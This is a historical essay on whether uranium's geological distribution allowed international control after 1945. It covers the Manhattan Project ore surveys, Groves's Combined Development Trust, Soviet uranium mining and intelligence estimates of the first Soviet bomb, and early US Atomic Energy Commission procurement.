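Seawater contains only about 0.003 parts per million of uranium, roughly a thousandth of the crustal average, but the oceans are so large that they hold 4 to 4.5 billion tonnes. That is over a thousand times the known reserves on land, according to a Chinese ministry's report cited in Xinhua's *China seeks to expand extraction of strategic minerals from seawater* (2026). The ratio is nearer 550 when compared with the 8.1 million tonnes in the latest Red Book, and the difference again depends on which ore is counted.

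Researchers extract uranium from seawater with an adsorbent, a material that uranium sticks to, and later wash the metal off. In February 2026 a Chinese research alliance announced that it had extracted uranium on a kilogram scale in real ocean conditions (GMT8 Press, *China has realized kilogram-level uranium extraction from seawater*, 2026), but making the plutonium for a single bomb takes tonnes of uranium.

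Adsorbents that extract uranium from seawater are improving quickly in the laboratory. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *New, efficient way to extract uranium from seawater reported* (2025) describes one promising material from Chinese universities. Global Times' *Chinese scientists make key material breakthrough for efficient uranium extraction from seawater* (2026) describes a later one, from another Chinese team, that took up 50.4 milligrams of uranium per gram of adsorbent from samples of real seawater, 8.4 times a US Department of Energy benchmark. The US start-up SuperCritical Materials licensed an adsorbent process from a national laboratory in July 2026 and hopes to work on an industrial scale. Nuclear News' *SuperCritical Materials licenses technology for uranium seawater extraction* (2026) shows the company's design for a ship with adsorbent fibres in chambers below deck.

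Nobody has shown that extracting uranium from seawater can compete with mining. Nuclear Engineering International identifies the adsorbent and the marine engineering as the critical costs, and TechRadar judged after the kilogram result that economical fuel would require breakthroughs that nobody had publicly demonstrated. Even if an adsorbent caught every atom, obtaining the uranium for one Nagasaki bomb would take about eight cubic kilometres of seawater. Chinese industry already uses some 193 billion tonnes of seawater a year for cooling, by Xinhua's figures, but that water contains only about 580 tonnes of uranium, less than 1 per cent of what the world's reactors need.

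If extracting uranium from seawater ever becomes cheap, every country with a coast will have a source of it, and owning deposits will no longer give anyone control of the metal. That is far beyond the period the Board was planning for.

### A common metal with few suppliers

A few suppliers can dominate the market even for a metal that many countries have. Seventeen countries mined uranium in 2023, but Kazakhstan produced about 39 per cent of it and six countries together produced over 90 per cent, according to the USGS. Australia had the largest resources in the ground but ranked fourth in output. National totals only partly reflect ownership, because foreign companies hold stakes in many mines.

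Control is more concentrated at the later stage of enrichment, where four organisations hold more than 99 per cent of the world's capacity, according to the USGS. Enrichment plants are expensive and technically difficult, and governments restrict the technology, so this concentration has little to do with geology.

Control of supply can change much faster than geology. A company can sell a mine, a government can seize one, or a new producer can undercut the old ones. The USGS notes that a 2023 military coup disrupted uranium production in Niger.

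## Wartime surveys and the claim that rich ore lay in few hands

At the end of 1945 the United States, Britain and their partners controlled nearly all the uranium being mined. General Groves reported this in a secret letter of 3 December 1945, which the State Department later published as *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*. The letter gave country-by-country shares of the kind that the Board of Consultants left out of its published argument the following March. It also contained a much less favourable forecast for when miners had to turn to poorer ore.

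### The Manhattan Project's three sources of ore

The Manhattan Project tried early on to get all the uranium it could. A December 1942 progress report, published by the National Security Archive, describes steps to procure "all available ore" and to develop new sources. The ore came from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, the Eldorado mine on Great Bear Lake in northern Canada, and the Colorado Plateau in the American West, where companies had mined sandstone for radium and later for vanadium.

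In *Raw Materials Activities of the Manhattan Project on the Colorado Plateau* (1997), the geologist William Chenoweth gives the army's figures for each source. The amounts below are converted to tonnes of uranium.

| Source | Uranium (tonnes) | Share of total | Average price per pound of oxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinkolobwe, Belgian Congo | 5,370 | 74% | $1.39 |
| Colorado Plateau, United States | 1,040 | 14% | $0.77 |
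| Eldorado, Canada | 875 | 12% | $2.23 |

A single African mine supplied nearly three quarters of the uranium. An observer in 1945 could reasonably conclude from these figures that control of a few mines would give control of the uranium supply.

The prices fit that conclusion less well. The Colorado ore was far poorer than the Congo's, yet its uranium was the cheapest of the three. Most of it came from tailings, the waste left after mills had extracted vanadium, so someone else had already paid to dig and crush the rock. The price may understate the full cost, because the army also paid for some of the treatment plants. Still, poor ore could yield cheap uranium if it had already been mined for another metal.

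### How the Murray Hill survey worked

In February 1943 the officers running the Manhattan Project decided to find out as much as they could about the world's uranium and thorium. They gave the job to Union Carbide, a chemical company that already worked for them at Oak Ridge and whose subsidiary supplied uranium from Colorado. Union Carbide set up a firm, the Union Mines Development Corporation, which worked at cost. An army office in New York called the Murray Hill Area supervised it. To keep the work secret, Union Mines posed as an international mining company with an interest in tungsten, molybdenum and vanadium.

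By Chenoweth's account, the survey staff first went through about 67,000 volumes, more than half of them in foreign languages, and wrote reports on every recorded occurrence of uranium ore. The company then sent geologists and mining engineers to more than 20 foreign countries and 36 American states. Other employees developed better portable Geiger counters and worked out how to use them to estimate the grade of ore in the field. Metallurgists experimented with nearly every known type of uranium ore.

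The Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) says that Groves's staff compiled information on more than fifty countries. For many of these, the survey probably depended on published geology alone. Published geology was a useful source because, according to Time magazine, no nation was secretive about its uranium before the bomb, and even the Soviet Union described its deposits in detail. D. B. Shimkin of Harvard later searched the Russian geological literature and found reports of uranium from Ukraine to far eastern Siberia. But American geologists could hardly go to Siberia to check these reports or search unexplored areas.

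Union Mines did most of its fieldwork on the Colorado Plateau, where it had 48 geologists and engineers in 11 field parties by February 1944. They told people they were looking for vanadium. Their secret reports could not contain the word "uranium", so they wrote "SOM" for the metal and "S-37" for its minerals. The army lieutenant who bought uranium in Grand Junction, Colorado, worked two blocks from the Union Mines office but learned what Union Mines did only after the war.

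These geologists prospected and mapped all the known exposures of one layer of sandstone, the Salt Wash, and calculated the ore in it from 3,000 samples and a limited number of drill holes. Government geologists who used the maps a few years later found that Union Mines had missed very few Salt Wash outcrops. The survey was much less thorough outside this layer. Union Mines examined the Chinle, another promising formation, only in the one area where miners had once produced radium from it. A rival vanadium company refused to let the geologists into its mines, and the army never approved the drilling they recommended. So even in the survey's best-studied region, the geologists mostly measured ore visible at the surface or in existing workings, in rock already known to contain it.

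The geologists estimated that the plateau held about 4.1 million tons of ore averaging 0.20 per cent uranium oxide. That is roughly 6,300 tonnes of uranium, not much less than the Manhattan Project obtained from all its sources. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission later put American reserves in 1947 at about 1,700 tonnes. Chenoweth thinks it used the same survey but left out the ore the geologists had only inferred. If one careful survey could yield two estimates that differed almost fourfold, the estimates for countries that Union Mines knew mainly from books must have been very rough.

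### How the Combined Development Trust bought control

President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust on 13 June 1944, with Groves as chairman. Its main task was to secure uranium and thorium outside American and British territory. The Trust answered to the Combined Policy Committee, a group of senior American, British and Canadian officials. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account to hide the spending from Congress.

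The most important purchase was the Congo's ore. In September 1944 the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, sent the American ambassador in London an agreement, printed in Spaak (1944), *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador*. The Trust would buy ore containing 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide, or about 1,300 tonnes of uranium, and the two governments would help get the equipment needed to reopen the mine. Belgium gave the two governments first refusal on all uranium and thorium from the Congo until the contract was complete and for ten years afterward, but it could keep reasonable amounts for its own research and industry.

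The agreement was a military secret, but a poorly kept one by 1947. In May of that year the American ambassador in Brussels forwarded a Belgian memorandum, Kirk (1947), *The Ambassador in Belgium (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*. According to the memorandum, "everybody knows" where the Congo's uranium went, and the only important thing still in doubt was how long the arrangement would last.

Groves described the Trust's other dealings to the Combined Policy Committee in December 1945, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*. Britain was negotiating with Travancore, a princely state in southern India, over beach sands rich in monazite, a mineral containing thorium. Mining there had stopped, and exports were under full control. The United States had an agreement covering Brazil's monazite. In Portugal the Trust wanted complete control of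 uranium deposits that were large enough only for "extensive experimental work". The Trust evidently thought even modest deposits were worth keeping from other countries.

Groves told the committee that the Trust's policy was to seek exclusive control of uranium and thorium wherever they lay, and asked it to confirm this. Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, saw no alternative, at least until governments could reach a wider arrangement with adequate assurances from other powers. Byrnes, Vannevar Bush and the British ambassador agreed. They were therefore buying up ore while their governments were promising to seek international control, but they could regard the purchases as an interim measure.

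"Control" in these deals usually meant a contract with a government or company that still owned the ore. Groves warned the committee of a worldwide trend towards nationalising uranium. Sellers also had some bargaining power. African Metals, which sold the Congo's ore, wanted a clause tying the price to gold. American law did not allow one, so the company got a 15 per cent premium on the American share instead.

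### Groves's figures for rich and poor ore

The letter of 3 December summarised the survey for Patterson. Groves divided uranium deposits by how soon anyone could use them and gave the share of each class that the "Trust group of nations" controlled.

| Material | Trust group's share | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium output of countries already producing | 97% | Not named |
| Large deposits of lower grade, capable of early commercial development | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
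| Large low-grade deposits, usable in ten years or more if cost is ignored | 35% (United States and India) | 65% (Soviet Union and Argentina) |
| Thorium supply | About 65% (India and Brazil) | Not named |

The 97 per cent is a share of what existing producers were mining, while the 60 and 35 per cent are shares of ore in the ground. The Nuclear Museum, for example, confuses the two when it writes that the Trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of "worldwide uranium ore". Groves did not claim this, and it is consistent with his figures for poorer deposits only if those deposits held very little uranium.

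He gave no tonnages, so the shares cannot be combined into one figure for the world, which would depend heavily on how much uranium each class of deposit held. Suppose the early-development deposits held ten times as much uranium as the producing mines, and the poorest deposits held ten times as much as those. The Trust group would then have controlled about 38 per cent of the total, close to its share of the poorest ore. The 300-fold estimate by Deffeyes and MacGregor would give the rich mines even less weight in the total.

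The 60 per cent was less secure than it looks, because Groves credited South Africa's deposits to the British Empire although South Africa governed itself. Its prime minister, Jan Smuts, told a meeting in London in May 1946 that the first American estimates for South Africa had been too optimistic and that later British ones were probably too low, according to the *Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers* (1946). Lord Portal, reporting on the British atomic programme at the same meeting, said recent investigations tended to show that earlier estimates of raw materials had been optimistic. So five months after Groves's letter, the people best placed to know thought uranium was, if anything, scarcer than they had believed. Smuts doubted that the proposals for international control were compatible with national sovereignty, and did not want the Commonwealth to rely on them.

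The thorium figure has a similar weakness. Groves counted Brazil's thorium as under the Trust group's control, but elsewhere in the letter he named Brazil, along with Argentina, as a country that might conceivably challenge the group in ten years or more. He thought the industrial growth this would require was improbable.

Groves thought only the Soviet Union and perhaps Sweden had both the ore and the industry to be possible challengers in the near future. He judged Soviet ore far inferior and probably unusable "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". The Combined Policy Committee heard that the poor Soviet and Argentine deposits would require a "revolution in extraction technique", and Groves told it there was no evidence of rich ore in the Soviet Union. Given how the survey worked, this mainly meant that nobody had published such evidence.

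All these opinions assumed that an atomic energy project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium, which Groves considered sound given what was known at the time. That is little more than 1 per cent of the uranium that the Manhattan Project acquired. Such a low threshold makes a monopoly harder to keep. Controlling 97 per cent of a market is usually enough to set the price, but a government that wants to stop others from building bombs has to worry about the remaining 3 per cent.

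Groves wrote that there was "no possibility" of complete commercial and political control of the world's uranium and thorium. He called his figures rough approximations, meant to show orders of magnitude in a constantly changing situation.

### A monopoly that would weaken within ten years

Groves's figures suggested that a monopoly was possible in the short term but unlikely to last. They put the Trust group's share at 97 per cent of current output, 60 per cent of the next large deposits and 35 per cent of the poor ore that might follow.

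The Trust's own policy would hasten that change. Groves told the committee that the Trust wanted to extract high-grade ore as early as possible and hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years. This made sense for a country that wanted bombs quickly and wanted to keep the best ore from everyone else, since uranium was more secure in the United States than in an African mine. But it would also use up the ore in which the Trust group had its greatest advantage. After about 1955, a country looking for uranium would find mostly poorer deposits, and most of the poorest ones on Groves's list were in the Soviet Union and Argentina.

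Even with almost all the world's output, the partners did not feel well supplied. During the war they had agreed to send all the Trust's uranium to the United States. The State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee* records Britain's 1946 request that half go to itself and Canada, and its warning that raw materials "may well become in short supply" as the three countries' programmes grew. Lilienthal, by then chairman of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, gave President Truman a similar report in April 1947. His record of the meeting, *Memorandum by the Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, says that imports were not in good shape and that the Belgians needed to drive another shaft. He thought some of the best prospects lay in South Africa's gold mines, where uranium was a by-product found in fair concentration and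 large quantity.

The international Atomic Development Authority would have owned or leased the Soviet and Swedish deposits along with the rest, so it would have been concerned with the number of places to control, not the Trust group's share. Groves's letter gives the Board some support on this point. Apart from the countries already producing, he named only six with large deposits, and all the known rich ore seemed to be in a few mines. His remark about complete control also applied to a buyer that had to persuade each government separately, whereas a treaty could have given the Authority legal rights everywhere.

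Groves estimated that the large low-grade deposits might come into use after ten years if somebody was willing to ignore the cost, and a treaty could not have changed that timetable. The Authority would therefore have had to start controlling much poorer ore within the decade or two the Board was planning for, perhaps soon after the Congo's best ore ran out.

### What the Board of Consultants knew

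The men who supervised the Board knew these figures. Groves and Bush both sat on Acheson's committee. Groves had written the letter, and Bush had heard it read at a meeting of the Combined Policy Committee. Byrnes had chaired that meeting a month before he appointed Acheson's committee. The Board repeatedly discussed its work with Acheson's committee and consulted its own geologists, so it had many chances to learn what the survey had found.

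It is less clear how much the Board did learn. The geology in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* agrees with the letter as far as it goes, but the report does not mention the difference in Groves's figures between the near future and the period ten years away. That difference is what matters most in his figures for anyone designing a lasting system. The Board may have omitted it from a public document for security reasons, or it may not have grasped how much the outlook changed once miners turned to poor ore.

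The historian Gregg Herken thinks the Board misunderstood Groves. In the notes for chapter nine of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, he writes that Lilienthal and his colleagues dismissed the general's objections as "shallow", without realising that a raw materials monopoly was central to his plan for lasting American atomic supremacy. Herken cites Lilienthal's journals and *The New World*, the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. But the Board could have missed Groves's strategy even if it had seen every number in the survey. Groves and the Board relied on much the same geology, but he wanted the United States to hold the rich ore for as long as it could, while the Board wanted to hand it to an international agency before other countries found their own.

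Outsiders could not judge between these positions because they did not have the figures. Groves wanted the figures kept secret even from American citizens, who might be tempted to profit from them. Lilienthal's *Memorandum by the Chairman-Designate of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* records that early in 1947 he and his fellow commissioners told a British diplomat that the law now required them to inform a committee of Congress about the Trust's raw materials arrangements. In April he was still urging the State Department to disclose the wartime agreement with Britain and Canada, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had not seen. The government did not release the Union Mines reports until the late 1950s and early 1960s.

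The Soviet government knew more about the Trust and the survey than most of Congress did. Donald Maclean, a diplomat at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, was a Soviet agent, and the Nuclear Museum writes that Stalin learned about some of their work through espionage. When Baruch proposed in June 1946 to put the world's uranium under one international agency, Stalin may already have known that the United States and Britain were trying to buy it all.

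## Soviet mining and the claim that poor ore was out of reach

The Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb with very little access to rich ore. In December 1945 Groves had judged Soviet deposits probably unusable unless "costs of production are completely disregarded", and he thought the use of large low-grade deposits of this kind was ten years or more away. He was roughly right about the cost but wrong about the timing. Soviet mines produced about 50 tonnes of uranium in 1946, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. By then most of its uranium came from Germany and Czechoslovakia, where the ore was somewhat better.

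### Poor ore in Central Asia and captured oxide

Before the war, Soviet scientists looked for radioactive minerals mainly to obtain radium. Almost all the deposits they knew of lay around the Fergana Valley in Central Asia, and most were poor, scattered and expensive to work. At the end of 1940, the scientists had 1.5 tons of uranium for their research (Mellor, 2021, *Soviet uranium boosters*). On 27 November 1942, the State Defence Committee, which ran the war effort, ordered uranium mining to begin. *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* (Medvedev, 2015) dates the Soviet atomic era from that order. The first mine was at Taboshar in Tajikistan.

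Two years later the government gave the mines to the NKVD, the secret police, which also ran the labour camps and sent prisoners to work in the mines. This did not help much at first. According to Mellor, the NKVD could count only 430 tons of available ore in the spring of 1945.

The best figures on grade come from Russian document collections. *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days* (Ichikawa 2021) uses them to reconstruct the industry. Central Asian ore averaged 0.07 per cent uranium in December 1946, less than half the grade of the Colorado ore that the Manhattan Project had used. Soviet plants recovered on average only 56 per cent of the uranium in the ore. In 1946 Combine No. 6, which ran the Central Asian mines, dug 18,000 tonnes of ore and extracted 7 tonnes of uranium, or one tonne for about every 2,600 tonnes of ore. This yield is consistent with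 the grade and recovery rate.

The government responded by adding workers. By April 1947 Combine No. 6 had 9,897 employees, nearly a quarter of the workforce of the directorate in charge of the bomb project. The combine had 21,120 employees in October 1949 and 32,039 in 1951. The ore did not improve, and in March 1951 it averaged 0.06 per cent.

Ichikawa notes that by the end of 1946, Soviet mines had supplied less than half of what the first experimental reactor needed. Captured uranium made up the difference. In 1945 the physicist Isaak Kikoin and others found 100 tonnes of crude uranium oxide in Germany, containing about 85 tonnes of uranium, and shipped it to the Soviet Union. The oxide came from Belgian Congo ore that had reached Germany after the German army occupied Belgium. The first Soviet reactor therefore ran largely on uranium from the colony whose output the Combined Development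 Trust was trying to monopolise. The captured oxide came close to the 100-ton working stock that Groves thought an atomic project needed.

### Jáchymov and Wismut

Marie and Pierre Curie discovered radium in ore from Jáchymov, on the Czech side of the Ore Mountains. The Red Army occupied the mines there in August 1945. On 23 November the Czechoslovak government signed a secret treaty that made the Soviet Union the sole buyer of its uranium, at the cost of production plus a normal profit. Zeman, in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*, suggests that the Trust's agreement with Belgium may have been the model, since Stalin was well informed about the Manhattan Project.

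In January 1946 the Czechoslovak foreign minister, Jan Masaryk, told the United Nations he hoped that no uranium from his country would be used for mass destruction. His prime minister telegraphed in alarm that such discussions were inadmissible because of the country's secret obligations to the Soviet Union under the treaty. The Soviet Union already had an exclusive claim on the Czechoslovak mine's output when the Board of Consultants proposed two months later that an international agency take over the world's uranium mines.

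Jáchymov was short of miners because Czechoslovakia was expelling its German population. Zeman found that 3,563 of Jáchymov's 7,966 workers in 1948 were German prisoners of war. The Communist government that took power that year began sending convicts there in March 1949. By January 1950 Jáchymov had 3,980 convicts, about two in five of them political prisoners.

The larger deposits were on the German side of the mountains. Zeman writes that in August 1945 nobody yet knew that Saxony had the richest uranium deposits in Europe, and Groves's letter that December mentioned neither Germany nor Czechoslovakia. Soviet geologists began searching Saxony the same year. In 1947 the Soviet government set up a company to mine the uranium they found there and later in neighbouring Thuringia. It called the company Wismut, German for bismuth, to disguise its purpose.

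The table shows the uranium the Soviet programme obtained from mines in each country, in tonnes. Rounding accounts for small differences in the totals.

| Year | Soviet Union | East Germany | Czechoslovakia | Bulgaria and Poland | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 15 | – | – | – | 15 |
| 1946 | 50 | 15 | 18 | 27 | 110 |
| 1947 | 129 | 150 | 49 | 10 | 338 |
| 1948 | 183 | 321 | 103 | 28 | 634 |
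| 1949 | 279 | 768 | 147 | 74 | 1,267 |
| 1950 | 417 | 1,224 | 281 | 135 | 2,057 |

Ichikawa's totals are close to these, at 101 tonnes for 1946 and 2,081 for 1950. The figures for individual countries are less certain. For Czechoslovakia in 1949, for example, Ichikawa gives only 84 tonnes.

East German ore averaged 0.15 per cent uranium in 1948, about twice the Central Asian grade but still poor. This average is a little misleading because the uranium lay in thin veins, some of them rich. *Уран для мира* (2014), a history of the company by its Soviet veterans (НП «Висмутяне»), describes how miners at Niederschlema-Alberoda, the largest deposit, packed the best lumps into metal boxes and earned a bonus for each box. Up to 80 per cent of the deposit's uranium came out this way. Sorting shops then used radiation detectors to separate lumps with more than 3 per cent uranium from ore with 1 to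 3 per cent. In 1954 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) concluded that only "a vast amount of hand sorting" could explain how much uranium the Soviets were getting from such low-grade deposits.

Wismut therefore shows how much uranium a government can extract from thin veins if it has enough labour. The Soviet Union's own mines are a better test of uniformly poor ore. They produced about 1,070 tonnes in six years, which would be enough for about 45 plutonium bombs at 24 tonnes of uranium each, or about 25 if the plants lost as much of the metal as they did in 1946.

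### How far the Soviet Union disregarded the cost

The veterans' history puts the number of Germans working for Wismut in 1950 at 198,000. Ichikawa, relying on a Soviet doctor's memoir, gives a peak of only 40,000. The higher figure seems closer to the truth, because one of Wismut's 29 units had about 25,000 German workers at the start of 1950. If the figure of 198,000 is right, Wismut produced about six kilograms of uranium per worker that year.

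Much of the work was primitive. Miners at Bärenstein in 1947 had no compressors to power their drills, so they drilled and loaded the rock by hand. Angelina Guskova, a doctor who specialised in radiation sickness, visited Wismut in 1957, when conditions had presumably improved, and still found cramped tunnels, weak ventilation, frequent fires and temperatures that could reach 70 degrees. Eighty per cent of the cases of silicosis, a lung disease caused by rock dust, had begun between 1949 and 1951, when managers sacrificed working conditions to raise output.

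According to Ichikawa, Soviet planners put the cost of a kilogram of Wismut's uranium in 1951 at 395 roubles, and raised the figure to 450 within the year. At the official exchange rate of four roubles to the dollar, 395 roubles was about $99, or 27 times what the Manhattan Project had paid for uranium from the Congo. The official rate overvalued the rouble, but even if the rouble was worth only a quarter as much, the uranium cost nearly seven times the Congo price. These figures leave out the damage to miners' health and whatever the state saved by using prisoners. Groves's phrase was therefore only a slight exaggeration, since the planners knew what the uranium cost but did not let that limit how much they mined.

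### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

Groves told Congress the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, according to *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), a Marginal Revolution blog post summarizing a book on the subject. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* attributes this forecast to his belief that Soviet industry could not give the scientists the support they needed. His confidence in the ore monopoly may have contributed, but it was evidently not his only reason.

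Uranium mattered more in the forecasts of the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates. In October 1946 the office expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible, and it repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. Steury (2005) observes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the forecasts became more precise but less accurate. British intelligence came closer, forecasting January 1951, though it also reasoned mainly from a shortage of uranium.

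The analysts had little information from inside the Soviet Union, so they started with its uranium supply, which they thought they could measure. They took estimates from prewar geological surveys and worked out how large a programme that supply could support. Steury writes that they believed the lack of high-grade ore cancelled out any advantage the Soviets had gained from spying or from recruiting German scientists.

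They also had contrary evidence. From December 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that a plant there was making very pure calcium, which refiners can use to turn uranium compounds into metal. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The CIA later obtained shipping documents that showed three railway wagons of calcium leaving for a Soviet uranium plant. Analysts calculated that the Soviets could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

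In June 1947 the office reported that the calcium suggested the Soviets were building two large plutonium reactors. But its analysts estimated that the Soviets had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. They concluded that a project of that size "cannot be supported" by so little ore, and that the programme must be going badly.

The analysts' estimate based on calcium proved more accurate. In 1948 the mines supplied about 53 tonnes of uranium a month, close to that estimate. By the end of 1950 the mines had supplied a total of about 4,400 tonnes, nearly twice what the CIA had thought the Soviets possessed, including uranium still in the ground.

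The reserve estimate itself was defensible. In January 1947, after sending out 245 prospecting parties, Soviet officials put their own country's uranium at only about 1,400 tonnes. The analysts' mistake was to treat known ore as a limit on what the Soviet Union could mine. By the mid-1960s, after much more exploration, the Soviet estimate had risen to 265,000 tonnes.

In July 1948 the CIA told President Truman that it had underestimated Soviet uranium. The memorandum, in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, raised the estimate of how many bombs the Soviets might build but kept mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first. A year later, a State Department official still described a "relatively short supply of uranium" available to the Soviets in a note published by the National Security Archive.

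After the test, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, Willard Machle, complained of an "almost total failure" and blamed uranium estimates based entirely on geological reasoning. Historians offer other explanations. Steury suggests that the analysts, most of them scientists, were not used to relying on information from spies, and he quotes a former colleague who blamed their hubris. Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, stresses that the office was preoccupied with Soviet intentions and neglected the atomic question. These explanations are compatible with Machle's. An office that paid little attention to the subject would have had less reason to question a number that looked scientific.

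Around 1953, however, the CIA judged Soviet uranium reserves sufficient for a large programme, and thought the rate of mining would depend on how the Soviet government balanced atomic energy against its other activities.

### Ore, espionage and industrial effort

Spies saved the Soviet Union time on the design of the bomb and the choice of methods. Its first bomb was largely a copy of the American plutonium bomb, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had described to Soviet intelligence. The historian Richard Rhodes thinks espionage sped up the programme by two years. Another historian, Alexei Kojevnikov, sees a more limited benefit. He thinks espionage may mainly have spared Soviet physicists some slow and dangerous experiments to find out how much plutonium a bomb needed. The CIA did not believe that the Soviets had benefited from spying on the Manhattan Project, so its predicted date for the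 Soviet bomb would probably have been too late even if it had been right about the ore.

Historians also do not entirely agree on the grade and location of Soviet ore. Steury says that the ore often contained as little as 1 to 2 per cent uranium, and that the deposits the CIA missed were in the Ural Mountains. The average grades of Soviet ore in Ichikawa's documents are less than a tenth of Steury's figures, and the early mines Ichikawa describes were in Central Asia, Ukraine and the North Caucasus. Steury's figures resemble the grades that Wismut shipped, so they may describe ore that workers had already sorted.

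The shortage of uranium did slow the Soviet programme, and a rough calculation suggests that without foreign uranium the first bomb might have come about a year later. The experimental reactor and the first plutonium reactor together needed about 150 tonnes of uranium metal. With losses of 44 per cent, Soviet mines alone would have supplied that much around the middle of 1948. The plutonium reactor started up in June 1948, using foreign uranium as well. But turning ore into reactor fuel takes months, and Soviet mines alone would have left little uranium for replacement fuel. People in the Soviet programme also credited the captured uranium with saving them at least a year. However, the government might have expanded its own mines faster without Wismut.

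Foreign ore mattered more for later Soviet bombs than for the first. It supplied four fifths of the uranium in 1950, and without it the stockpile would have grown much more slowly. The Trust's purchases abroad probably slowed that growth too, since they forced the Soviet Union to use labour on poor ore that it could have used elsewhere. A delay like this was very useful to a government trying to stay ahead in an arms race. The Atomic Development Authority, however, would have needed to prevent even a first bomb, and the poor ore of Central Asia was already a threat to that goal in 1946.

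## Later discoveries and the claim that new deposits would be limited

In 1946 the Board of Consultants expected prospectors to find more uranium, but it thought that high concentrations occurred only in limited areas that one agency could survey and control. By the IAEA's figures, output peaked in 1959 at 34,000 tonnes of uranium from mines in South Africa, Canada and the United States. That was more than 30 times what the world had mined in a year before the war. In North America alone, prospectors found over 20,000 occurrences of uranium. However, very little of the new ore was rich, and Groves's surveyors had known about some of the largest sources in 1945.

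### Forecasts of new ore in 1946

Some people predicted this growth at the time. Bernard Brodie, a Yale professor who edited Brodie and Dunn's *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) and wrote two of its chapters, argued that governments now valued uranium so highly that intensive prospecting would follow and reveal many new deposits.

Brodie thought it rather unlikely that anyone would find wholly new deposits as good as those at Shinkolobwe in the Congo or in Canada, because radioactivity makes uranium easy to detect and there were already fifty years of records. On this point he agreed with the Board. But he expected much more ore in regions already known to contain some, and could hardly imagine that Russia had no more workable deposits. He also thought that, within wide limits, the grade of the ore mattered little, because ore accounted for such a small part of the cost of a bomb.

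He was right about the cost. In the 1960s, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's total spending on American uranium came to about 6 per cent of all the money Congress had given it. His comparison with gold was weaker. He noted that companies mined gold from ore containing a fifth of an ounce per ton, and that vast quantities of granite held at least that much uranium. But a fifth of an ounce of gold was worth $7 at the official price, while the same weight of uranium would have earned five or six cents at the price the Commission guaranteed two years later.

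The technical experts at the United Nations also predicted, in the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), that new searches and new ways of extracting uranium from low-grade deposits would "greatly increase the potential supplies". They put uranium production at the start of the war at close to 1,000 tons a year. Perhaps the main difficulty for control, they wrote, was that producers could also get uranium from the ores of other metals, mainly vanadium, and from old mine waste, tailings and slag. An agency that owned every uranium mine would still have to watch these other industries.

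The experts evidently did not think growing supplies ruled out control, since they found nothing in the scientific facts to show that control was unfeasible.

### What the Atomic Energy Commission was willing to pay

American uranium mining had almost stopped when the Commission took over from the Manhattan Project at the start of 1947. *Summary History of Domestic Uranium Procurement Under U.S. Atomic Energy Commission Contracts* (Albrethsen and McGinley, 1982) records 55 men working in 15 mines on the Colorado Plateau and one mill running at half capacity.

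According to *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the Commission thought by March 1948 that it had enough uranium for its immediate needs, but nearly all of it came from one mine, Shinkolobwe. That mine would supply about 2,000 tons of concentrate a year through 1950 and run out by the end of 1952. Concentrate, which mills make from ore, is mostly uranium oxide. Canada could add no more than 150 tons a year, and the Colorado Plateau perhaps 300 once the Commission had renovated the old mills. The ore that geologists had definitely located on the plateau would yield a total of little more than 1,000 tons. Geologists inferred that there was six times as much, and American phosphate rock and shale might hold many times more than that.

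Hewlett and Duncan conclude that "cost, not quantity was the issue". In a sense, how much uranium the United States could produce depended on how much the Commission would pay. John Gustafson, who ran the Commission's raw materials programme, estimated that American concentrate would cost $20 a pound or more, while concentrate from the Congo cost $3.40 delivered.

Gustafson could not offer $20, because the Belgians would have wanted more for their ore. He relied instead on private companies and the prospect of a steady market. In April 1948 the Commission guaranteed a minimum of $3.50 a pound for ten years for high-grade ore, and offered $10,000 to anyone who found a new deposit of very rich ore. It set a separate scale for the poorer ores of the Colorado Plateau. According to the Library of Congress (2021), this scale started at $0.30 a pound for ore with 0.10 per cent uranium oxide. Gustafson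 expected the programme to raise the plateau's output from 100 tons a year to 300.

The Commission soon offered better terms, which *Uranium Hints For The Prospector And Miner* sets out. For ore with 0.20 per cent oxide, it paid $3.50 per pound of oxide, plus a development allowance of 50 cents a pound and a haulage allowance of 6 cents per ton of ore for each mile, up to 100 miles. A ton of this ore contains four pounds of oxide, so a miner could earn $16 for it, or $22 if it was hauled 100 miles. The Commission also paid premiums for richer ore, and a new mine could qualify for a bonus of up to $35,000.

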